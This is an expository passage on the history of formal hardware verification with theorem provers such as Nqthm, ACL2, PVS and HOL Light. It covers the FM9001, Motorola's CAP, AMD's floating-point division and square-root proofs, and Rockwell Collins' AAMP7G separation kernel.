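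LSI Logic tested the FM9001 after manufacture, and in 1992 Ken Albin built a single-board computer around it and ran several programs. In 1994 Lawrence Smith connected it to an industrial chip tester for a more thorough check. By the end of that year, Brock and colleagues had found no operational bugs. That is good evidence for the proof, although the FM9001 was a research chip and never had the heavy use that exposes rare faults in commercial chips.

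### Machine code for the Motorola 68020

The designers of the FM9001 could keep it simple enough to verify. Yuan Yu, a student of Boyer and Moore, instead studied a widely used processor, the Motorola 68020, and programs that other people had written for everyday use. *Automated Proofs of Object Code For a Widely Used Microprocessor* (Yu, 1993) describes a model of about 80% of the instructions available to user programs, with all 18 addressing modes. The model omits the supervisor mode that operating systems need, decimal arithmetic, and most instructions whose effects Motorola's manual describes as partly undefined.

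Yu's proofs were about the bytes that a compiler produced, so they required neither a correct compiler nor a mathematical definition of C. For example, to verify a greatest-common-divisor function written in C, Yu compiled it with the GNU C compiler, extracted the 60 bytes of machine code with a debugger, and gave them to Nqthm as numbers.

The preconditions of each theorem are that the code is in memory where the program counter points, the stack has enough room, and the arguments are in their proper places. The conclusion is that after a stated number of instructions the right result is in the right place, the program has returned to its caller, and memory outside the intended area is unchanged. Since the theorem gives the number of instructions, it also proves that the program terminates.

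The largest application was the Berkeley Unix library of C string functions. Yu proved 21 of the 22 functions in the standard and omitted *strerror*, which needs a model of input and output. The work exposed three bugs:

- *strxfrm* should return the length of the source string. If the caller allowed it to copy zero characters, it skipped the loop that counted them and returned 0.
- *memmove* should return its first argument, but failed to do so when there was nothing to copy.
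- *strtok*, in a version from P. J. Plauger's book on the C library, could try to use a null pointer as an address. Nqthm kept failing to prove that memory location 0 was readable, and this led Yu to the faulty lines.

Moore and Heule mention the three bugs together with the Berkeley proofs, but the *strtok* bug was not in Berkeley code. Only the first bug was still unknown when Yu reported it. Berkeley had corrected *memmove* about a year before, and Plauger had already found the error in *strtok*. All three bugs occur in edge cases that programmers easily forget to test.

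### Pipeline hazards in Motorola's processor

The first industrial contract came in late 1993, when Computational Logic had begun replacing the slow Nqthm with ACL2. Motorola's government systems group in Scottsdale, Arizona, was designing the Complex Arithmetic Processor (CAP), a digital signal processor for communications equipment. According to Brock, Kaufmann and Moore's *ACL2 Theorems about Commercial Microprocessors*, Brock moved to Scottsdale for the first seven months, and then a Motorola engineer, Calvin Harrison, worked in Austin for 18 months.

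The CAP was far more complicated than the 68020. Programmers could see 252 registers, compared with the 68020's 16 general-purpose ones, and a single instruction could change well over 100 of them. Up to ten registers helped determine which instruction came next. This complexity made the chip fast. Motorola designed it to compute a 1,024-point Fourier transform, a standard step in signal processing, in 131 microseconds. There was no compiler, so engineers wrote the programs, which the CAP papers call microcode, by hand and stored them in read-only memory.

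Programmers also had to allow for the pipeline, which started each instruction before the previous ones had finished. A pipeline hazard arises when this overlap changes the result, for example because an instruction reads a register before an earlier instruction has written to it. Suppose that register A holds 5, and that a program adds 2 to A and then copies A to B. In a simple three-stage pipeline, where a write takes effect at the end of its cycle, the following happens:

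| Clock cycle | Add 2 to A | Copy A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch | |
| 2 | Read A: 5 | Fetch |
| 3 | Write A: 7 | Read A: still 5 |
| 4 | | Write B: 5 |

Someone who reads the program one instruction at a time expects B to hold 7, but it holds 5. Many processors detect such a conflict and make the second instruction wait, as the hardware in Manolios's example does. *Formally specifying and mechanically verifying programs for the Motorola complex arithmetic processor* (Brock and Hunt, 1997) reports that the CAP's pipeline did not do this. Its programmers had to avoid the conflict themselves, for example by putting an unrelated instruction between the two.

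### Two models and a test for hazards

Brock wrote two ACL2 models of the CAP, one with the pipeline and one without. The pipelined model started out simple and incomplete but grew to cover all legal instructions, input and output, traps and interrupts, omitting only a few reset sequences. The team validated it by comparing it with Motorola's own engineering model. After running a complete modem program, the two models agreed on every bit of every register a programmer can see. Other tests exposed discrepancies. Most were errors in the ACL2 model, but some were bugs in the CAP design, which co-simulation found before anyone had proved anything about the programs. The ACL2 model's speed helped. Kaufmann and Moore report in *ACL2* that it ran three times as fast as Motorola's simulator, which was written in C.

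The model without the pipeline shared perhaps 90% of its definition with the other and was much easier to reason about, but it gave wrong answers for programs with hazards. Brock therefore wrote an executable test for hazards and proved that the two models agree on any code that passes. In outline, the theorem is:

```
no-hazards(s)  implies  pipelined(s) = pipeline-free(s)
```

Here *s* is a state of the machine, including its program. Like Sawada, Brock compared the two models with the pipeline emptied, following a method of Jerry Burch and David Dill. ACL2 ran both models for three clock cycles on symbols instead of numbers and compared the resulting expressions. In the example above, the pipelined model leaves the old value of A in B, while the other model leaves A + 2. These expressions differ, so the proof fails unless the test excludes the program.

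Brock worked out the details of the test from failed proofs of this kind. The team identified over 50 hazards. Most of the rules were already folklore among the few CAP programmers, but it was hard to be confident that the folklore was complete. The test also had to accept real programs, so Brock relaxed it until it passed every signal-processing program in the CAP's read-only memory, then reran the proof to confirm the new version. The theorem shows that passing the test is sufficient, but some rejected programs might also run correctly.

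The main obstacle in the proof was the size of the expressions. At first, ACL2 took about ten minutes to expand three cycles and produced a formula of about 300,000 lines. After Brock spent a couple of days choosing which rules the simplifier should use, the same expansion took a few seconds and produced about 3,000 lines.

Hunt and colleagues list the verified hazard test as a main result of the project. Brock also built the test into a tool that engineers could use without knowing formal methods. The tool's reports depended on both the theorem and the rest of the tool's code, which nobody verified.

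### The filter and the peak finder

Brock then proved two programs correct on the simpler model, which had no pipeline. The theorems, like Yu's, were about binary code.

The first program was a finite impulse response filter, one of the most common operations in signal processing. Each output is a weighted sum of recent inputs:

```
y[n] = h0·x[n] + h1·x[n−1] + h2·x[n−2] + ...
```

For example, with two weights of ½, each output is the average of the last two inputs, which smooths the signal. The program had only 30 instructions, but its inner loop was a single instruction whose effects depended on 9 memories, 3 stacks and 31 registers. Brock proved that the program computes this sum in the CAP's fixed-precision arithmetic, as long as nothing overflows. The proof does not cover whether a given set of weights makes a good filter or avoids overflow. Moore and Heule credit the code to Motorola's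 engineers, but Brock and colleagues state that Computational Logic wrote it as an example, based on an algorithm by a Motorola engineer.

The second program, 5PEAK, came unchanged from the chip's read-only memory. It finds the five largest values in a list and their addresses, in just over one clock cycle per value. The values pass through a row of comparators, each of which keeps the larger of two values and passes the smaller to the next. If 3, 9 and 4 arrive in that order, the first comparator keeps 3 until 9 arrives, then passes 3 to the second, which keeps it until 4 replaces it.

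When the last value enters the row, some comparisons remain. The program therefore feeds in five copies of the largest number the CAP can represent, which push the remaining values through. The row starts filled with the smallest such number. Either number may occur in the real data, so the proof has to show that the program never reports the meaningless address of a filler value. Because the list can have any length, the proof uses induction, and it succeeded only after a subtle generalisation of a key lemma. The specification was much simpler. It sorts the values with their addresses in descending order and takes the first five.

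Each program took Brock about a month, out of 31 months on the project. The specification had taken 15 months, partly because Motorola kept changing the design, and libraries of general lemmas had taken another six. Brock and colleagues concluded that such projects repeatedly require startup work, and that later proofs about the same machine take much less effort. Brock and Hunt put the total effort by everyone at both companies at more than eight person-years.

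Model checking was the main alternative. The CAP's loops count down fixed-size registers, so a model checker could in principle examine every case. Brock and colleagues believed that both programs were beyond the model checkers of 1996, which could often handle small input values but rarely the full range. They believed the same of the division routine of AMD's K5, which Computational Logic verified in a separate project in 1995.

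### The gap between the model and the chip

The FM9001 theorem covered the design down to the netlist from which LSI Logic made the chip, whereas the CAP theorems only relate two ACL2 models to each other, and programs to one of those models. According to Brock and Hunt's *Formal Analysis of the Motorola CAP DSP* (1999), the ACL2 model was translated by hand from a series of drawings in which Motorola's engineers had specified the hardware. Brock and Hunt believed that the model matched Motorola's specification bit for bit, but they based this belief on careful translation and tests.

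The team proved that the hardware was equivalent to the ACL2 model for only one small part, a unit that generates memory addresses, so an error elsewhere in the circuits could have made a verified program fail on the real chip. That proof also began with a translation by hand. Brock and colleagues had planned a program to translate Motorola's design files into ACL2 automatically, but dropped it for reasons they described only as non-technical and beyond their control.

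Motorola had not yet fabricated any CAP chips in 1996. The 1997 paper gives the implementation's size as 1.8 million transistors. It is unclear whether Motorola ever put the processor into a product, so the verified programs have no known record of use in the field.

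## AMD's floating-point units

In May 1995, while Brock was still working on Motorola's processor, AMD hired Computational Logic to check the floating-point division operation of an unreleased processor. A few months earlier, an error in the same operation had embarrassed Intel, AMD's main competitor.

### The Pentium division flaw

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, noticed that Intel's Pentium processor computed the reciprocals of certain large primes incorrectly. In the best-known example of the flaw, the Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and returned about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382.

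The Pentium used a kind of long division called SRT, after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher. At each step the hardware used the leading bits of the divisor and the current remainder to look up the next quotient digit in a table, then subtracted that multiple of the divisor. Digits ranged from −2 to 2, so a later digit could correct one that was slightly too large or too small. Five table entries held 0 instead of 2. When a division reached one of them, the hardware subtracted nothing, leaving a remainder too large for later digits to correct. Intel estimated that this happened about once in nine billion random divisions, so ordinary testing was unlikely to expose the error.

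The flaw cost Intel $475 million, according to *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*, which describes later work by Arm and the toolmaker Mentor. Bryant (1997) also cites a later Intel error, a wrong overflow flag in the Pentium Pro and Pentium II, as evidence that floating-point circuits are hard to get right.

AMD was then designing the K5, its first processor in the Pentium's class, and could still fix mistakes in the design because it had not yet manufactured the chip. A theorem prover could check a proof of the division algorithm quickly and in private. AMD needed both, because the algorithm was a trade secret that outside mathematicians could not review, and there was no time for the slow scrutiny that published proofs receive.

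### What a correct quotient is

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a significand that is at least 1 and less than 2, and a power of 2. For example, 1/3 is 4/3 × 2^−2. In binary the significand 4/3 is 1.010101..., which never ends, so a processor has to round it. With a four-bit significand, the nearest numbers below and above 1/3 are 0.3125 and 0.34375. Rounding toward zero gives the lower one, and rounding to nearest gives the upper one. A program can also select rounding toward plus or minus infinity.

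IEEE 754, the standard for such arithmetic, determines the answer in every case. Each operation must behave "as if it first produced an intermediate result correct to infinite precision" and then round that result in the chosen mode. For division, this becomes the theorem

```
divide(p, d, mode) = round(p/d, mode)
```

Here p/d is the exact rational quotient, and the mode specifies the number of bits and the direction of rounding. The theorem requires the hardware to return exactly the specified bits, without even a small error in the last place.

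Rounding the exact quotient once can give a different result from rounding it in stages. Suppose the exact quotient is 1.734375 and the final format has only two bits, so the candidates are 1.5 and 2. Rounding once gives 1.5, the nearer candidate. If the hardware first rounds to four bits, it gets 1.75, which is exactly halfway between the candidates. The standard breaks ties in favour of an even last bit, so the second rounding gives 2.

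The K5 avoided this with "sticky" rounding, which drops the extra bits and, if any of them were not zero, sets the last remaining bit to 1. For example, 1.734375 is 1.101111 in binary. Sticky rounding to four bits gives 1.101, or 1.625, and rounding that to the nearest two-bit value gives the correct result, 1.5. The last bit preserves the fact that nonzero bits were dropped, so the result can't be mistaken for a tie. A later rounding is safe if it removes at least two more bits.

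### Refining a reciprocal

The K5 performed division in microcode, using the chip's existing circuits for addition, subtraction, multiplication and rounding. Tom Lynch of AMD designed the algorithm. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1996) present it as 32 assignments in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel*. Each assignment either rounds its result in a stated way or comes with a claim that the result fits exactly in a given number of bits.

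The first six lines compute an approximation to 1/d, where d is the divisor. A table supplies a rough value x, and the microcode then improves it twice with the Newton-Raphson formula

```
x' = x(2 − dx)
```

To see why this works, let *e* be the relative error of x, so that dx = 1 − e. Then 2 − dx = 1 + e, and dx' = (1 − e)(1 + e) = 1 − e². Each step therefore squares the relative error. For d = 1.5 and a first guess of 0.6, the values are:

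| | x | dx | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After one step | 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| After two steps | 0.66 × 1.01 = 0.6666 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The K5's table gives a much closer first approximation to the divisor's reciprocal. It has 128 entries, one for each possible setting of the first eight bits of the divisor's significand, since the first bit is always 1. The entry for 1.5 is 170/256, or about 0.664, which has a relative error of 1/256.

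Lynch, Moore and Kaufmann needed to bound the error for every divisor, and each table entry covers an interval of divisors. Within an interval, the product of the divisor and the entry increases with the divisor, so the error is largest at one end. They wrote an ACL2 function that checks both ends of all 128 intervals, and proved that any table that passes has a relative error below 3/512 for every divisor. ACL2 ran the function on AMD's table in a few hundredths of a second. This kind of check is well suited to catching an error like Intel's, where a few entries among many are wrong.

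In exact arithmetic, squaring 3/512 twice would leave an error of at most about 1.2 × 10^−9. The microcode is a little less accurate because it rounds products to 32 bits and computes 2 − dx by inverting the bits of dx instead of subtracting. The team proved that, even with these effects, the approximation never exceeds 1/d in magnitude and its relative error is below 2^−28, about 3.7 × 10^−9.

### Quotient digits and the final sum

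The reciprocal is not accurate enough for a 64-bit quotient, so the microcode uses it for long division with very large digits. Moore and colleagues illustrate this in decimal with 430 divided by 12. The reciprocal of 12 is approximately 0.083, and each digit of the quotient may have two decimal digits. At each step the algorithm multiplies the remainder by the reciprocal, rounds the result away from zero, and subtracts the corresponding multiple of 12.

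| Remainder | Times 0.083 | Quotient digit | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 35.69 | 36 | −2 |
| −2 | −0.166 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.00332 | 0.0034 | −0.0008 |
| −0.0008 | −0.0000664 | −0.000067 | 0.000004 |

The first digit is too large, so the next is negative and corrects it. The four digits add up to 35.833333, and the true quotient is 35.83 with the 3 repeating. The K5 does the same with four digits of 24 bits each, except that it rounds the last one toward zero.

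The corrections work only if the remainders are exact. Multiplying a 24-bit digit by a 64-bit divisor was too much for the K5's 32-by-32-bit multiplier, so the microcode splits the divisor into two halves and subtracts the two products separately. The team proved that these steps lose no bits. If q0, q1 and q2 are the first three digits and p3 is the remainder after them, it follows that

```
p/d = q0 + q1 + q2 + p3/d
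```

The computed last digit, q3, only approximates p3/d. The rest of the proof shows that this does not matter, relying on the fact that each digit is much smaller than the one before. The exponents of successive nonzero digits differ by at least 23.

Two errors affect the size of the next digit. The reciprocal is slightly too small, which makes the digit too small, while rounding away from zero makes it larger. In the decimal example, the first product is 35.69, below the true 35.83, and rounding raises it to 36. Each error alone is within the required limit, and because they have opposite signs, their sum is too. If they had the same sign, the argument would only show that their sum is within twice the limit. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, call the rewriting that separates these errors perhaps the most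 surprising move in the proof.

The microcode adds the digits from the smallest up, with sticky rounding for every sum but the last. A lemma named Sticky Plus justifies this. If *y* is sufficiently smaller than *x*, and *k* is large enough, then

```
sticky(x + y, n) = sticky(x + sticky(y, k), n)
```

So the hardware can round the small part before adding it without changing the sticky rounding of the total. The last term, q3, affects the result only through its sign and whether it is zero. The exact value p3/d has the same sign and is zero exactly when q3 is, so the proof can replace q3 with p3/d. The sum then equals p/d, and the last addition rounds it in the mode the program requested.

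### Nine weeks of work

Moore, Kaufmann and Lynch started the proof in June 1995 and finished in mid-August, nine weeks after Computational Logic first saw the microcode. Only Moore worked on it full-time. The proof has more than 1,600 definitions and lemmas. Many of them are facts that designers of arithmetic hardware had long relied on but nobody had stated and proved in ACL2. *AMD5k86 Floating-Point Division* calls these facts "floating-point folklore".

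The theorem covers all dividends and all nonzero divisors in the chip's widest format, which has 64 bits of precision. This includes numbers too small to be stored at full precision. The team also proved that every intermediate result fits in its assigned register, which particularly interested AMD's designers.

The proof uncovered no bugs, but Moore and Heule note that it was complete before AMD fabricated the chip, so it could still have prevented an expensive mistake. It also remained useful as the description of the hardware changed, because ACL2 could replay the whole proof in about two hours, and Moore did so after each change. Every change corrected a slight difference between the description and the real hardware units. None exposed a bug, but the changes indicate that the remaining risk was a mismatch between the description and the hardware.

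The proof assumes that the adder, multiplier and rounder are correct. The function *round* appears on both sides of the main theorem, in the microcode and in the specification. The verifiers proved several properties of *round*, but not that it meets IEEE 754. They also left out infinities, signed zeros and the codes for invalid results, which AMD checked by exhaustive testing.

### Square roots in a logic without irrational numbers

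David Russinoff, who led AMD's later proofs, began with the K5's square root. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5 Floating-Point* reports that AMD changed the square-root microcode as a result of the analysis. The earlier division proof had only reassured AMD.

Square roots raise a difficulty that division does not. ACL2 has rational numbers but no irrational ones, so it has no number √2 to round. Russinoff instead proved a statement about rational numbers on either side of the root. Let *w* be the computed square root of *b*. For any nonnegative rationals *l* and *h*,

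```
if l² ≤ b ≤ h², then round(l) ≤ w ≤ round(h)
```

If b = 2 and results are rounded to the nearest four-bit number, √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42, whose squares are 1.9881 and 2.0164. Both bounds round to 1.375, so *w* must be 1.375. For any irrational root, *l* and *h* can be chosen close enough together that they round to the same number, and the rational statement then determines *w*.

### The Athlon and bugs that testing had missed

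AMD sold the K5's successor, the K7, as the Athlon. Its division and square root ran directly in hardware designed by Stuart Oberman, so the proof could no longer rely on an underlying multiplier and rounder being correct. It had to work up from operations on bits to exact arithmetic.

*A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication* (Russinoff, 1998) proved that the Athlon's multiplication, division and square root meet the standard's requirement. The prover's input contained about 250 definitions and 3,000 lemmas, in addition to an earlier theory of rounding. One goal was to find how wide the multiplier had to be, so Russinoff left the width as a variable and proved the theorems for widths above about 75 bits. Division and square root have to be correct to 68 bits, and the multiplier has to be wider than that because their intermediate steps add rounding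 errors.

The first proof attempts exposed two design flaws that some 80 million tests had missed. ACL2's *INTERESTING-APPLICATIONS* covers all five elementary operations, including addition and subtraction, and reports that proof attempts uncovered RTL bugs that hundreds of millions of tests had missed. More testing might have caught some of these bugs before the chip went on sale, but the proof attempts exposed them while the designers could still correct them. The final theorems also rule out any other bugs of the same kind in the model.

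Russinoff also published the argument in ordinary mathematical notation, with proofs that a reader can check by hand, except for the accuracy of certain lookup tables. Confirming that took about 100,000 table accesses and a million arithmetic operations. In Russinoff's view, announcing that an obscure program has approved a result does not satisfy the obligation to support it.

### Translating RTL into ACL2

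Russinoff's 1998 model came from a C program that AMD had used for early tests of the design. It described the hardware at the level of bits, but it was not the RTL from which AMD generated the circuits. AMD therefore built a program that translated RTL into ACL2. Russinoff used this translator to prove that the Athlon's floating-point adder meets the standard (*A Case Study in Formal Verification of Register-Transfer Logic with ACL2*, 2000).

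AMD had its own RTL language at the time, which was simple enough to have a clear mathematical meaning. A later translator accepted a subset of Verilog. Russinoff's *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL at AMD Using the ACL2 Theorem Prover* describes the use of this translator on a series of AMD's floating-point units.

The translation turns each signal in the design into a function of the clock cycle *n*. Seidel (2011), in *Formal Verification of an Iterative Low-Power x86 Floating-Point Multiplier with Redundant Feedback*, gives small examples, which in simplified notation look like this:

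```
Verilog:  assign imm1 = in1 | (in2 & in3);
Model:    imm1(n) = in1(n) or (in2(n) and in3(n))

Verilog:  always @ (posedge clk) out1 <= in2;
Model:    out1(n) = in2(n − 1)
```

A wire depends on other signals in the same cycle. The register *out1* updates at a clock edge, so its value in one cycle comes from *in2* in the previous cycle. Seidel's version then simplifies these functions and uses ACL2 to prove that the simplified and direct translations are equivalent.

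No theorem shows that the direct translation agrees with Verilog, because Verilog is not defined mathematically. For the Athlon, the evidence that the model matched the RTL was the co-simulation on 100 million inputs described in the opening section.

### The library of rounding lemmas

A specification in terms of rational numbers and a design in terms of ANDs and ORs have little vocabulary in common. Russinoff's lemmas connect them. One of the simplest concerns the OR of two numbers, which has a 1 in each position where at least one of them does:

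```
if y < 2^n, then (2^n · x) OR y = 2^n · x + y
```

For *n* = 3, *x* = 1 and *y* = 5, the lemma gives 1000 OR 0101 = 1101, or 8 + 5 = 13. The two numbers never have a 1 in the same position, so no carries arise and OR gives the same result as addition. The proof is by induction on *n* and removes the last bit of each number at every step. With the lemma as a rewrite rule, the simplifier can replace such an OR with a sum and continue with ordinary arithmetic.

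According to Seidel, AMD's library contained more than 600 definitions and theorems by 2011. It is part of the public ACL2 distribution, and Russinoff later used it at Arm with a different modelling language (Russinoff, 2019).

AMD's later proofs built on this library. Moore and Heule's list of ACL2's achievements includes the verification of all elementary floating-point arithmetic on the Opteron, AMD's server processor after the Athlon. According to the ACL2 manual, AMD carried out similar proofs for every major floating-point unit it fabricated after the Athlon, and IBM used ACL2 to verify division and square root on its Power4.

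Seidel's multiplier is a good test of how well the approach carried over to new designs. To save power and space, it multiplies in up to three passes through a smaller circuit. Between passes, it keeps the partial result as two numbers not yet added together, which avoids waiting for carries. The design was almost finished when verification began, and nobody had simplified it to make the proof easier. Seidel wrote the specification in the same form as those for the Athlon and Opteron, which helped confirm that the new unit would give the same results as the old ones.

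Seidel's proof also led to at least four hardware changes that removed logic or shortened delays, because the verifier had worked out precisely which signals mattered. When AMD put two slightly different copies of the multiplier in a second processor core, verifying them took little additional work.

### Proofs about algorithms and proofs about RTL

The AMD theorems all use similar equations, but they differ in which object they describe and what they assume about it.

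| Proof | Subject of the theorem | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| K5 division, 1995 | Division microcode, translated into a formal language | The translation is right, and the adder, multiplier and rounder work |
| Athlon multiplication, division and square root, 1998 | A bit-level model based on a C program | The model matches the RTL |
| Athlon adder, 2000 | The RTL, translated by a program | The translator is right |

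By Intel's account, the Pentium flaw arose when a script dropped five entries from a correctly calculated table while copying it into the hardware. A proof about the SRT algorithm with the intended table would have succeeded even though the chip divided incorrectly. Only a proof about the table in the actual design could have caught the error.

Several groups proved theorems about SRT division after the flaw became public. Moore and colleagues point out that none of these early proofs required defining floating-point numbers or rounding. Russinoff's *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider* presents a proof for the integer divider of an AMD processor code-named Llano. The proof starts with the SRT algorithm and proceeds through increasingly detailed models to the RTL, whereas earlier published work had dealt only with the algorithm.

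Even a proof about one unit's RTL depends on how the units around it behave. Seidel's multiplier cannot accept a new instruction during its extra passes, and two instructions must not finish in the same cycle. A separate scheduler has to prevent both conflicts. Seidel therefore proved in ACL2 what the multiplier does when instructions arrive at permitted times, and used a commercial model checker to verify the relevant properties of the scheduler. Kaufmann and Moore point out that AMD's processors contain many unverified components, and that a verified one can fail if it receives inputs that its theorem excludes.

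Sumners's *Formal Verif. At AMD.. then and now.. ACL2 or not* describes the company's ACL2 work as primarily floating-point. AMD mostly tried industrial model checkers for cache controllers and the circuits that connect a processor to memory. Floating-point units suit theorem proving unusually well because a public standard already provides a short, exact specification.

### Intel's proofs

Intel also used theorem proving. John Harrison joined the company in 1998 and used his own prover, HOL Light, to verify division, square root and transcendental functions such as sine and logarithm for the Itanium processor. Itanium performed division with short software sequences that refined an approximate reciprocal, much as the K5's microcode did. HOL Light supports real numbers, so Harrison could state theorems about square roots and sines directly. IEEE 754 did not then require correct rounding for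 transcendental functions, so his theorems about them bound the error instead. Other Intel teams verified the circuits themselves. *Formal Verification of the VAMP Floating Point Unit* describes a gate-level proof by O'Leary and colleagues that combined model checking with theorem proving, but their published account omits exceptions and very small numbers and defines rounding without a direct link to the standard. *Proof Engineering in the Large* describes a proof for the Pentium 4's divider that connects the high-level statement of correctness to the RTL in a single framework.

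## Rockwell Collins and Green Hills: proving that partitions stay separate

The avionics company Rockwell Collins most wanted to prove that one program on a processor cannot learn another program's secrets. AMD's verifiers could take their specification from a published standard, but Rockwell Collins had no such standard for this property, so its researchers had to formulate it themselves. They did so after ten years of work on the company's processors, starting with ordinary correctness proofs about microcode.

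### Microcode proofs for the AAMP5

Rockwell Collins designs its own processors, the AAMP family. Members of the family and its predecessor have run the displays of the Boeing 747-400 and the autopilots of the 757 and 767. In 1993 NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored a trial in which Collins and the research institute SRI International used SRI's prover, PVS, to verify part of the microcode of a new member, the AAMP5. According to *Formal Verification of the AAMP5 Microprocessor* (1995), the chip had about 500,000 transistors, while earlier formally verified designs had tens of thousands.

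The theorem for each instruction has the same form as the one-step equation in the opening section, except that the hardware runs all of the instruction's microcode instead of taking one step. Different people at Collins reviewed the instruction-set and hardware descriptions, to reduce the risk that both would contain the same misunderstanding.

The team found two errors in the microcode before proving anything, because writing a precise specification exposed ambiguities in the informal one. Collins had also planted two errors in the microcode it gave to SRI. One was a real mistake that engineers had discovered only after the first chips were made, and the other was designed to escape inspection, testing and simulation. The proofs exposed both planted errors and no others. Two planted errors are a small sample, but few verification projects have tested their method this way.

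The proofs were expensive, and nobody could tell how much of the cost would recur. NASA, Collins and SRI therefore repeated the work on the AAMP-FV, a simpler processor designed for uses such as automatic landing. Collins never manufactured it. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* gives the figures for both projects.

| | AAMP5 | AAMP-FV |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | about 500,000 | about 100,000 (estimate) |
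| Instructions in the set | 209 | 80 |
| Instructions proved correct | 11 | 57 |
| Hours spent on specifications | 2,274 | 268 |
| Hours per proved instruction | 308 | 38 |

Part of the saving came about because the AAMP-FV had no pipeline and its designers had made it easy to verify. The team could also reuse its PVS libraries and proof strategies, and the chip's designers now knew enough PVS to write the specifications themselves. Proofs for similar instructions resembled one another, so each additional one took less work.

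### A model fast enough to replace the simulator

Another complaint about the AAMP5 project was that the engineers had to write one description of the chip for design and another for proof. For the JEM1, the first Java processor, Rockwell Collins tried to use a single ACL2 model for both simulation and proof. The model ran at about 90% of the speed of a C model, which *Executable Formal Models (EFM) Project* describes as "C-like execution speeds".

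Such speed is hard to reach in a language without side effects. A C simulator changes a register by overwriting it, but an ACL2 function has to return a new machine state that differs from the old one in that register. Copying hundreds of registers and arrays for each change would be far too slow. But if no later part of the program uses the old state, the computer can overwrite it and get the same result. Rockwell Collins first did this with its own tools. ACL2 release 2.4 then added a built-in version called single-threaded objects, according to *Evaluatable High Assurance Microprocessors* (2002).

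The JEM1 was also the company's first processor to divide its work into partitions. It relied on a separate chip to control memory access, according to *A High Assurance Partitioned Development Environment* (2003). The company built that unit into its next processor, the AAMP7, whose certified version is the AAMP7G.

### Partitions in the AAMP7G

If each function on an aircraft has its own computer, it is easy to show that the functions do not interfere. Putting them all on one processor saves weight and power, but someone then has to show that they still do not interfere. Rushby proposed in 1981 designing a secure system as if it were a set of separate machines, with a small kernel whose only task is to let them share a processor. If this separation kernel works and is configured correctly, evaluators don't need to examine the program in an unclassified partition to know that it cannot read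 secrets from another partition.

Hardin (2010), in *Design and Verification of Microprocessor Systems for High-Assurance Applications*, describes the AAMP7G's separation kernel, which is implemented in microcode. Each partition has fixed time slices, during which it has the processor to itself, and a list of memory areas it may use. A hardware unit checks the address of every memory access, withholds the data on a forbidden read, and stops a forbidden write before it reaches memory. A partition's interrupts wait until its next time slice. The tables that hold the schedule and memory rights normally lie outside every partition's memory, and only microcode interprets them.

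This design kept the proof small. The verifiers had to show that the partitioning microcode works correctly and that no other microcode accesses the tables, but they did not have to prove that the processor adds correctly.

### The separation property

Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet (2003), in *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy*, stated the property that the kernel has to satisfy. It is now known as GWV, after their initials. They divide the machine's state into named memory segments and use five functions:

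- *current(s)* is the partition that is running in state *s*.
- *segs(p)* is the set of segments associated with partition *p*.
- *dia(g)*, for "direct interaction allowed", is the set of segments that may affect segment *g*.
- *select(g, s)*, written here as s[g], is the content of segment *g* in state *s*.
- *next(s)* is the state after one step.

Let D be the segments that belong to both dia(g) and segs(current(s)). The property is that for any two states *s* and *t* and any segment *g*,

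```
if    current(s) = current(t),
      s[g] = t[g], and
      s[h] = t[h] for every segment h in D,
then  next(s)[g] = next(t)[g]
```

After one step, the content of a segment depends only on its own old content and on the segments of the running partition that are allowed to affect it. The formula expresses this by comparing two states that may differ everywhere else. If *g* is always the same in both states after the step, nothing else can have influenced it.

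Suppose partition A keeps a secret number in segment *a*, and partition B keeps an unclassified number in segment *b*. A may read *b*, but nothing may flow from *a* to *b*. So segs(A) and dia(a) both contain *a* and *b*, while segs(B) and dia(b) contain only *b*. Consider two states in which A is running and *b* is 3. The secret is 5 in the first state and 8 in the second.

| What A's step does | First state afterwards | Second state afterwards | Is *b* the same? |
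|---|---|---|---|
| Adds *b* to *a* | a = 8, b = 3 | a = 11, b = 3 | Yes |
| Adds 1 to *b* if *a* is odd | a = 5, b = 4 | a = 8, b = 3 | No |

The first step is legitimate. The second reveals a single bit of the secret, which is enough to violate the property because the two states agreed on everything that is allowed to affect *b*, but *b* ended up with different values.

A leak can also happen when the processor switches partitions. Suppose the microcode does not clear a register *r* after A's turn, and *r* still holds A's secret when B adds *r* to *b*. Then *b* becomes 8 in one case and 11 in the other. The property rules out this leak too, since *r* is not in dia(b), but only if the model of the processor contains *r*. A model that left the register out could satisfy the theorem while the real chip leaked. Alves-Foss and Taylor raised this objection in 2004, and added that a model whose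 steps are too long can hide an interaction within a step. Hardin accepts that a careless choice of any of the functions would defeat the purpose of the proof. Rockwell Collins relied on inspection and review to show that its choices were right.

Even a processor that never changed anything would satisfy the property, because any two states that agree on a segment would continue to agree on it.

### From one step to whole runs

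A run of *n* steps has a recursive definition:

```
run(s, 0) = s
run(s, n) = run(next(s), n − 1)    for n > 0
```

In the example, two states match if they agree on *b* and on which partition is running. The claim is that if *s* and *t* match, so do run(s, n) and run(t, n), whatever secrets *s* and *t* contain. For *n* = 0 there is nothing to prove. For larger *n*, the separation property guarantees that next(s) and next(t) agree on *b*, since only *b* may affect *b* whichever partition is running. If they also agree on which partition runs next, they match, and the induction hypothesis covers the remaining *n* − 1 steps.

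The condition about the next partition is a separate assumption. If a processor gave A an extra turn whenever *a* was odd, each step could still satisfy the separation property, but B would get its turn later in one run than in the other, and *b* would soon differ. The AAMP7G avoids this because its schedule is fixed in advance and no program in a partition can influence it.

Greve and colleagues tested their property by using it to prove that a firewall works. Only the firewall, partition F, may pass data to partition B, and only through a segment called the outbox. They call data black if it contains nothing sensitive. The proof assumes that F never puts sensitive data in a black outbox, and that a system with only black data cannot produce sensitive data by itself. They proved that if B's segments all start black, they are still black after *n* steps.

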